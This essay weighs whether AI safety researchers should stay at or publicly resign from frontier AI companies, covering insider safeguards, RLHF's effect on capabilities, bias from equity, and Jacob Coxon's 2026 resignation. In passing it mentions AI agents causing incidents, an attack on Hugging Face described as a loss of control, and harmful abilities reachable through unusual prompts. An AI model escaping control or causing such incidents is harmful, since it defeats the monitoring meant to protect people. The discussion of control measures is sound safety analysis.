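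Nanda and Soares came closer to agreeing about method. Nanda suggested writing internal memos and sharing alarming examples of model behaviour in popular company channels, which would get colleagues' attention without attracting journalists. Soares agreed that this was probably better than a public statement for a researcher with no public profile. That left them disagreeing only about the few researchers who give interviews. Nanda explained that companies let people speak to the media only if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and that communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast. He tries to say only true things and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that listeners who thought he was speaking his mind fully might draw some wrong conclusions, which he considered a real drawback, but an acceptable one.

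Soares considers that drawback close to decisive. In his view, safety researchers who may discuss their work only if they leave out that they find the whole situation insane are helping to reassure a public that ought to be alarmed. He proposed that researchers test their company by mentioning in passing, in a friendly tone, that it would be better if everyone stopped. If the company objected, they could explain why this subject is different from ordinary corporate controversies. If it still objected, he would rather they left and gave that as their reason. Nanda thought this would reveal little about the company, because the press office and the engineers who choose safety techniques are different people, and an employee can influence one group while the other ignores them.

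Nanda is right that a cautious press office does not prove that the engineers won't listen. But this does not answer the complaint about the public, who hear only what the press office allows. Soares's argument has less force against Nanda than against many of his colleagues, because Nanda doubts that a ban would work and so isn't hiding support for one. A researcher who privately wants a halt but gives cheerful interviews creates a false impression that Nanda's silence does not.

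Staff may also fear speaking out more than the danger warrants. A former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a vague dread of speaking publicly while at both companies, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific worth fearing. Someone doing capabilities work at Anthropic said that they regularly called for a slowdown inside the company and that this did them little harm, but they did not expect the same to be true at other companies. Hubinger and Marks could speak bluntly in September 2026 and stay at Anthropic, as Soares would have predicted. But their chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time, so their experience is a poor guide for someone whose employer is not.

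### How much a few people can do

Rogero also doubts that insiders can steer a company. An insider must gain a position of influence, keep their own judgement, push the company against its financial interests, and then survive the reaction long enough to make a difference. He thinks safety-minded staff at OpenAI have already tried this and lost.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from almost equally gloomy assumptions in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is in a hurry and mostly indifferent to the risk of misaligned AI, but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They can't stop a launch or demand a large share of the computing power, but they can introduce safeguards that need few resources and don't annoy their colleagues, and they can collect evidence of dangerous behaviour that might persuade others. Outside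 researchers can help by developing techniques that such a small group could implement.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Rogero asks whether insiders can change a company's direction and Shlegeris assumes that they mostly can't. They disagree about whether safeguards that are easy to adopt are worth having. If a model is so dangerous that only stopping would help, Shlegeris's ten people can do little, and their presence may make the company look more responsible than it is. But those ten people could save a great many lives without persuading the company to change its strategy if monitoring and limits on what a model can access would prevent many disasters.

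If the work needs about ten people, as in Shlegeris's picture, a company with 30 concerned staff can lose nine and still do it, but a company with 12 can't. The last few concerned people at a reckless company may therefore be more valuable than the same number at Anthropic, if they have the skills and access to put safeguards in place. They are also likely to have the least support from their colleagues.

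Even a modest request can fail, as when the two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring. But the company became much more willing to act after its agents had caused trouble. By August, according to eWeek, it was tightening its sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model under test) and its models' network access and permissions. There is no published account of whether it used the two employees' suggestions. Still, executives want solutions quickly after an incident, and they are likely to turn to current staff who have one ready. A safety researcher who expects more incidents therefore has a reason to stay even without winning arguments now, though only if people survive the company's next accident.

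## What staying costs: faster development, lent credibility and changed judgement

A safety researcher who stays to be ready for the next accident may do harm in the meantime. Their research can make the company's products more attractive, and their presence can reassure people who should be worried. The job may also change their view of how much these harms matter.

### How a safety technique improved the product

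Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that has learned only to predict text. Asked how to fix a leaking tap, it may produce more questions about taps, because a web page might continue that way. People then compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people consistently reward harmless answers, the model gives more of them. But Dung and Mai point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that rewarding helpful answers also makes an erratic model easier to use.

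The method made models much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that such training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If so, the training gave customers access to abilities that had been hard to reach but left the harmful ones in the model, where an unusual prompt could still bring them out.

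Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) while at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he stood by that work but denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. One commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which they credited mostly to RLHF. They guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as some $10 billion of investment, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Another commenter thought the ChatGPT team would have come up with RLHF or something equally good anyway.

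That last reply applies the replacement argument to an idea instead of a worker. If someone else would soon have invented the technique, Christiano did little to speed up the race, but he also did little to make models safer, except by bringing the safety gains forward. The $10 billion figure is a guess with no calculation behind it.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, describes two more ways safety work can speed up capabilities. Tools for inspecting a model can help engineers turn it into a product, and a study of dangerous abilities can give colleagues the idea of building them. Neither is as well documented as the case of human feedback.

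### The doomed climber

Safety work might do harm even if it never gave a company a single new idea. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not stop her falling, so anyone who hands it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

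1. A safety failure is certain to happen. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

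We should therefore not adopt the measures. The argument doesn't apply to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

Most depends on the first premise. Suppose that the damage from a first failure doubles with each generation of AI, and that a safety measure postpones the failure by k generations. A failure that would have done damage D now does 2^k·D. If the measure also has a probability q of preventing failure for good, the expected damage is (1 − q)·2^k·D, which is lower than D only if

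q > 1 − 1/2^k.

To do more good than harm, a measure that delays failure by one generation must therefore have a better than 50% chance of preventing it, and one that delays it by three generations needs a chance above 87.5%. If failure is certain, every such delay does harm.

But damage cannot keep doubling for ever. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until a failure might be fatal, though they suspect that AI could do worse things than kill everyone. If the first failure would cause extinction, delaying it does not make it worse, and even a small chance of preventing it is worth having. The argument is therefore weakest for a researcher who thinks the next generation of AI could kill everyone.

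Anyone who denies that failure is certain has to explain how safety could keep pace with AI's growing power. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it could, because all safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. If AI helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm will fluctuate, and a single period in which the power to harm is greater could be enough for disaster.

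Dung and Mai agree that no technique can be perfectly reliable, but say that several can back each other up. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in only one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, however, the risk is still 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. The strength of this reply to the first premise therefore depends on how far the safeguards fail in different conditions.

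Another reply is to accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles, but they make an exception for handles fixed to the rock. Handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall, so they may be worth installing. This concession is bigger than it looks, because monitoring a model and limiting what it can access, the kind of safeguards that Shlegeris's ten insiders might install, are more like handles than chalk.

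A third kind of reply is that we should not focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it would make the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but we clearly should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the AI case is less clear because later disasters are not fixed in advance. An early failure might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, while a good safety record might attract funding and bring the final disaster closer.

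In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader asked whether it assumed its conclusion. Another objected that the main safety measure some people propose is to stop building more powerful AI, which would be like getting the climber down. A third said that people are rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. The third reader's point counts against the third premise. If a company would release its next model with or without a safeguard, the safeguard does not make AI more powerful. Researchers can ask whether a company would release its model without their own work. Work that a company needs before it can sell a model is much more like chalk than work it could do without.

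### Should small accidents happen?

Preventing small accidents might also remove the warnings that could lead people to ban dangerous research. Cappelen and Hawthorne argue this in a separate paper with Simon Goldstein, and suggest that safety advocates put more effort into using accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They add that companies could pass off an accident as a fixable glitch, and that the most dangerous systems may give no warning.

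Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply in *AI Survival Stories* that they never proposed causing accidents. They also deny that their strategy means allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, in which people allow an accident when others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know they could have prevented it. This defence does not cover a safety researcher who keeps the job and lets things go wrong, since the company employs them to prevent accidents. The argument might give such a researcher a reason to resign, but it doesn't excuse working badly. Sterri and Skjelbred also observe that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to campaign on it convincingly.

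Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons for calling for a slowdown, so it served as a warning without anyone having to hold back a safeguard on purpose. As long as companies keep neglecting safeguards their own staff ask for, a shortage of warnings is probably not the main worry.

### Lending the company a good name

Remmelt also accuses the companies of "safety-washing", arguing that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. Safety staff may therefore help a company grow even if their research achieves nothing. Amodei's story about candidates who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices supports the point about recruitment, although he tells it in the company's favour.

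Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt would welcome staff who narrowed the uses of an AI product, as engineers do in other industries, but would prefer companies to leave nearly ceremonial safety posts empty and admit that they were being reckless. Shiller thought even a ceremonial post was useful, because the person in it could keep track of what the company was doing and leave a written record of internal warnings. Capabilities researchers might also take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. For Remmelt, the crux was whether insiders would blow the whistle. The OpenAI employees whose emails about weak monitoring later reached the press are an example in Shiller's favour, though the emails came out too late to prevent the attack.

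A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Remmelt's post applied the replacement argument to safety-washing too, saying it would continue without any given researcher, just slightly less effectively. Remmelt preferred to ask what would happen if a whole community stopped endorsing these jobs, and would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take them. Remmelt had also complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed commercial roles at AI companies, such as prompt engineer. The organisation defended listing some non-safety jobs, but removed the prompt-engineering one and restored missing links to its article on the risks of working at such companies.

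How much credibility a safety team lends a company depends on how common outsiders think such teams are at reckless companies. Suppose that 95% of careful companies have one and so do 80% of reckless ones. Someone who thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and then learns that it has a safety team, should raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 54%. If they wrongly believe that just 20% of reckless companies have one, they will raise it to 83%. One resignation changes neither figure, because the company still has a team. A resignation matters more if the researcher is well known and people trust the company because that person works there.

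A researcher can try to correct the impression in public. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he prefers Anthropic's attitude to safety to that of some competitors, so his choice did signal a real preference. But he also put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said that Anthropic might cause or help to cause such a disaster. He would not feel obliged to defend the company, or to speak up whenever he disagreed with it. Readers of the essay will know the limits of his endorsement, but most people who hear that the company employs a philosopher to shape its model will never read it.

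A company can also give a researcher credibility. In the discussion under Elmore's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that working at a frontier company gives people recognised expertise, which helps them get a hearing when they talk about the dangers. He thought a Google DeepMind paper on safety had far more influence than it would have had from an unaffiliated group. Elmore regards papers of that kind as toothless, and thinks the companies do their greatest damage by keeping concerned people quiet. On Elmore's account, some have signed confidentiality agreements, others have never been hired but hope for a job, and many defer to friends who work there.

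### Does the job corrupt people?

More broadly, Elmore claims that a newcomer to a company of 1,000 people doesn't influence it and that the influence "goes entirely the other way." In 2016, Elmore thought it worthwhile to put safety-minded people into OpenAI, while it was small and someone might still shape its culture. Elmore thinks this changed around the launch of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and an obvious race to win. Cotton-Barratt replied that the idea that corruption is inevitable did not match his impression of the people involved.

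A commenter called Jason identified two assumptions worth testing even for those who reject Elmore's conclusion. People may underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and they may overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. Jason suspected that almost everyone believes they give more influence than they receive, but across a whole group the two must be equal.

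Whether a job changes people's judgement is hard to test by comparing insiders with outsiders. Employees might think well of their company because the job changed them, because only people who already thought well of it applied, or because the doubters have left. They might also have learned something true about it. Zarkesh recognised the extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving, but one person's recollection can't separate these explanations. Experiments can separate them by assigning people to a side at random.

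*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, tested whether people judge evidence differently when they know their side before reading it. Pairs of students read the same documents about a real road accident in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both earned a bonus for guessing close to what a judge had awarded. When students knew their side before reading, the motorcyclist's representatives guessed about $18,600 more on average than the driver's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from how people take in evidence once they know which conclusion suits them.

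Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found something similar outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). International debating competitions assign experienced debaters to a side at random, and their factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the opposing arguments, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

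Medical research gives an idea of what happens when the interests are real and last for years. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that drug and device studies were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Some of it may come from what sponsors choose to study rather than what their researchers believe.

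None of these studies followed AI researchers. Together they make it quite likely that a job at an AI company shifts people's judgement in the company's favour, but they do not support Elmore's claim that everyone who takes one will be corrupted. The students and debaters favoured their own side but still took account of the evidence. Even a small shift may change the decision of someone who was almost undecided about whether to stay.

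### How equity keeps people in place

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, or rights to shares, that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. After 18 months, they own $1.5 million and would lose the other $2.5 million by resigning. If the shares have tripled in value by then, resigning would cost them $7.5 million. The cost of leaving rises with the company's success, and may be highest when its models become most dangerous. Companies can also grant new shares each year, so that employees always have unvested shares to lose. Some people give up their unvested shares anyway, as Coxon did.

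Employees keep their vested shares if they leave, so the shares give them a reason to want the company to prosper whether or not they stay. Someone with $5 million in shares loses $1 million if a pause in development cuts the share price by a fifth. Elmore considers even an ordinary investment in an AI company hazardous, because it links the investor's success to the company's. Carlsmith points out that an insider with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of their own shares much more directly than an outside investor can.

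There is some evidence that equity keeps staff quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while they were misreporting their accounts. Among those companies, the ones that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. The study cannot prove that the options kept staff quiet, because companies did not grant them at random. But employees with stock options are closer to the position of an AI researcher than students in an experiment are.

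### Precautions, and whether they work

Carlsmith took more care over these problems than most people who change jobs. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing specifically about his work there. He may publish anything else, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He expects informal pressure and lack of time to restrict him too, and would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write roughly as much as he wants.

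He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, though he admitted that he already owned other AI-related stocks. To avoid absorbing his colleagues' outlook, he intended to stay in touch with people with a variety of views. It also helped that he had published many of his beliefs about AI before he joined. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of Anthropic's staff, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, since he might learn something, but he would feel the same confidence if his judgement were slowly shifting.

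One commenter thought Carlsmith's essay read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. Because he published his beliefs, others can at least compare his later views with them.

Nobody appears to have tested whether such precautions work for AI researchers, but research on bargaining suggests that some work better than others. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), a follow-up to the motorcycle experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700, compared with $21,800 among students not asked to do this, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In another version, telling students about the bias did not help,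 because they expected to find it in their opponents. A researcher would therefore probably gain more from regularly writing out the best case for resigning than from knowing that insiders can be biased.

Jason proposed that people working at an AI company live well below their salary, keep a social life outside the company, and publicly set yellow and red lines. Crossing a yellow line would make them seriously reconsider the job, and crossing a red one would commit them to leaving. Carlsmith's condition about his writing resembles a yellow line, but it is vague because he alone decides how much writing is enough. A clearer red line might be the company releasing a model without running a test it had publicly promised to run.

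Evidence from another field suggests that commitments of this type can change behaviour. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account and told them they would lose the money in it if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Only 11% signed up, but the whole group offered the account was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a group that was not offered it. The difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

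A urine test is hard to dispute, and the smokers could not reclaim their money by explaining that circumstances had changed. A researcher can always find a reason why a red line no longer applies, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Researchers can make this harder by listing events that an outsider could verify, setting a date to review the list, and giving it to someone outside the industry who will ask about it.

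## Public resignation as a warning

A researcher who resigns because their company has crossed a red line affects the company's work and the balance of opinion inside it. If they also say publicly why they left, they can change what voters, politicians and other researchers believe about the danger, and the company can't undo that by hiring a replacement.

### What a costly act tells an outsider

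AI companies have said for years that their technology could be dangerous. Outsiders struggle to interpret these warnings, because they are easy to make and may make the product sound powerful. A sacrifice is harder to fake. If a researcher loses $1 million by resigning, outsiders learn that the researcher valued leaving at more than $1 million.

The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in the 1970s, using education as his example. A degree can show employers that an applicant is capable, even if the course taught nothing useful, because capable people find degrees easier to earn. A sincere researcher loses as much by resigning as an insincere one, but has more reason to accept the loss.

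Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is reckless, and then a researcher there resigns and forfeits pay. The observer thinks the chance of such a resignation was 5% if the company is reckless and 1% if it is careful. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 would be reckless, and five of those would see such a resignation. Nine of the 900 careful companies would also see one. Five of the 14 resignations would therefore come from reckless companies, so the observer should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%.

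Only the ratio between the two chances matters, and here it is five to one. If the researcher had criticised the company without giving anything up, the ratio might be 1.5 to one, and the estimate would rise to 14%. The ratio also falls if the researcher had other reasons to leave, such as exhaustion or a better offer. A sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong, so a ratio of five to one assumes that the researcher was well placed to judge.

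The researcher's colleagues complicate the sum. Suppose that 100 people have the same information, and that each independently has the same 5% or 1% chance of resigning:

| What the observer learns | Chance if reckless | Chance if careful | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular researcher resigned | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| At least one of the 100 resigned | 99% | 63% | 15% |
| Exactly one of the 100 resigned | 3% | 37% | 1% |

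Suppose one of a company's 100 employees quits, and a reckless company would have lost about five. Someone who hears only about the resignation should hardly react, because in a large staff somebody usually quits. Learning that the other 99 stayed should leave them less worried than they were before the news. Few people do this arithmetic, but many wonder why the others are still there if the danger is so great. A colleague who stays and says that the warning is right gives them an answer.

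### Beliefs that people keep to themselves

Colleagues can stay silent about a view they all hold. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for saying what is safe rather than what one thinks. Because each person hears only what the others say in public, they all underestimate how many share their view.

Kuran illustrated the effect in a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. One person in a group of ten will oppose the government whatever the others do. Two more will join once two people are speaking, a fourth once three are, and so on up to a ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never join. At first, one person protests and nobody follows. Then a bad experience makes one of the next two slightly bolder, so that a single protester is enough. The second protester brings in a third, and soon nine of the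 ten are protesting. Only one person's attitude has changed slightly, and an observer would have had no way of predicting the result.

Kuran also noticed that the pressure can reverse. Once a view has won, people who never held it start saying they do, so public support first understates private support and later overstates it.

This account partly fits AI companies. Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit to fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reports that Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade. But the fear was already public. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in July 2026 over 1,100 employees had signed a letter about slowing AI development.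 Current staff expressed the fear bluntly much less often than they held it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, prefers a different idea, the availability cascade, which Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not there is new evidence. Outsiders gain information when insiders reveal what they thought all along, but not when millions of strangers repeat a claim. Both seem to have happened in September 2026, so the number of people who saw Coxon's warning is not evidence for or against it.

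### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, but had spent only the last four months at Anthropic. Staff there receive no shares until they have stayed six months, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so he left with none. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was also leaving the industry.

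Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in seven posts that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that OpenAI staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic staff had, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He expected AI systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He did not think private companies should decide alone whether to begin the final stage of the race, and suggested the solution might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that people could lose effective control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

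Coxon revealed no hidden misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore better evidence that the race is dangerous than that Anthropic was already breaking its own rules.

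Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who kept his job, agreed with Coxon and gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who also kept his job, then wrote a thread in a personal capacity, saying that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour, as Nolan reported.

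Joe Benton, whom Lichtenberg describes as an Anthropic researcher, also called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Benton had resigned about two weeks before Coxon, and Coxon's posts only made him explain his reasons sooner, though International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) gives the impression that he and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind followed Coxon in leaving. Benton also vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, who had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

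Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count. These figures overstate the audience because one person can view a post several times, but the post had about 28 times as many views as the next most viewed resignation of this kind.

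Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the warning as becoming far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. Hubinger replied so soon that nobody can say how far the post would have spread without him, but the two complemented each other. Coxon had given up money, which made the fear look sincere, but he was junior, new to the company and not a safety researcher. Hubinger's support made the fear look well informed because he knew the safety work as well as anyone, though he had given up nothing and people could suspect him of promoting his employer.

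Their agreement comes close to proving Coxon's claim that senior people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, because Hubinger and Marks are two of those people. It supports less strongly Coxon's charge that Anthropic is also irresponsible, which Hubinger did not endorse. It is only slight evidence that AI will be that dangerous, because all of them had worked at the same company and drew on much the same evidence.

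Hubinger could make this contribution only because he had stayed. If he had resigned a month earlier, he would have been replying as another former employee. He also would have had nothing to reply to if Coxon had stayed and kept quiet.

### What the critics said

Some critics attacked Coxon's credentials, arguing that he had been at the company too briefly to judge it. He was there for four months, or six weeks by some critics' count. The objection is fair to raise against his forecasts about losing control, since he did not work on alignment. It matters less to his report of what colleagues say in private, which anyone who spends time with them can hear.

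Others saw an organised campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that Coxon arranged some publicity, as people who resign with a message normally do, but that nobody involved expected such a response. Such planning means that the quick early sharing was not spontaneous, though it does not make the sacrifice any smaller.

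A more damaging suspicion was that talk of extinction is advertising. Axios reported that Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon had answered this charge in advance by giving up any stake in Anthropic's value. His OpenAI shares weaken this defence slightly, but someone hoping to raise OpenAI's share price would hardly accuse the company of irresponsibility and propose a ban on improving its products. Hubinger had made no such sacrifice, so his best defence is the long record that Benton described.

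A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for not saying what anyone should do about the danger. His thread mentioned a temporary ban, but only in a single line that did not amount to much of a plan.

Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere but wrong about extinction, which Lambert considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. In his view, staff at the leading companies work with an almost religious energy that distorts their forecasts, and they underestimate how much people and organisations will slow AI's self-improvement. He worries more about biological risks and attacks on critical infrastructure. He also expects the episode to do harm by polarising opinion, so that people who dismiss extinction will dismiss every other safety concern too. One reader replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement.

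There is some evidence of the reaction Lambert fears. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that a senior House Democrat said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, although the same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI.

### Earlier departures

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. He agreed to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because almost nobody knew why he had gone, his departure could not warn anyone. He published his full account only in 1985. No other scientist followed his example, and the United States dropped two bombs in August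 1945. Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found and which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. At 75 he was giving up little, and he did not accuse Google, which he said had acted responsibly. People listened because he had helped to invent the technology and was now alarmed by it. Later that month, he and the heads of the three leading companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. But an open letter calling for a six-month pause had already started a public argument in March, so Hinton's resignation was one of several causes of these events.

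When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Within two weeks, OpenAI had set up a new safety committee on its board. Leike then joined Anthropic, which meant he gave up less by resigning. The move also gave sceptics a reason to discount his criticism of a rival, though it was consistent with his claim that OpenAI was the problem.

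Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left in April. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He ultimately kept them. After the *Vox* report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

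Secret terms like these mislead the public because they make silence look like approval. Suppose that 40% of people who leave a reckless company would criticise it if they could, compared with 5% of those who leave a careful one. An observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is reckless should lower that estimate to about 7% when someone leaves without complaint. If a contract keeps everyone quiet, their silence is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%, but an observer who doesn't know about the contract will lower it anyway.

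Kokotajlo's refusal helped free other former employees to speak. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Laws such as California's SB 53 later granted part of what they asked for. Kokotajlo went on to write forecasts about AI, and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the day Coxon resigned.

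Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic, which gave him far better credentials than Coxon to warn about safety. When he resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril". The post drew about 1 million views. But his letter was vague about what Anthropic had done wrong, and he planned to study poetry. PC Gamer mocked the letter and quoted a reader who had never seen a resignation letter with footnotes. None of his senior colleagues added a number or an admission that reporters could use, and no political response on the scale of September's followed.

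### How much of September 2026 was Coxon's doing?

The clearest effect was on politicians. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, with proposals that included a special session and a select committee on AI. Solender credits Coxon with starting the frenzy. Some of the ideas were older, since Representative Ted Lieu already had a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems and Senator Bernie Sanders was already preparing one to pause advanced AI.

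This attention produced no federal law. A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 18 September the House had left early and was not due back until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). California did create systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors in early September, but the bills behind them had been before its legislature since the previous year.

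The companies changed more than the law did, but Coxon deserves less of the credit for that. Four days after his posts, Amodei called for a slower pace of development in an essay, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he attributed his change of course to developments in AI, not to the resignation. He also had the heads of rival companies ready to respond almost at once, which suggests that he had been preparing the essay before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have affected when it appeared and how many people read it.

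OpenAI's pause in training on 25 September and its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra each had an immediate cause of its own. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that committed them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a hoax earlier that month. Public alarm probably helped change the politics, but by then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all disclosed further incidents, and Lau and colleagues describe the accord as a response to the whole month's events.

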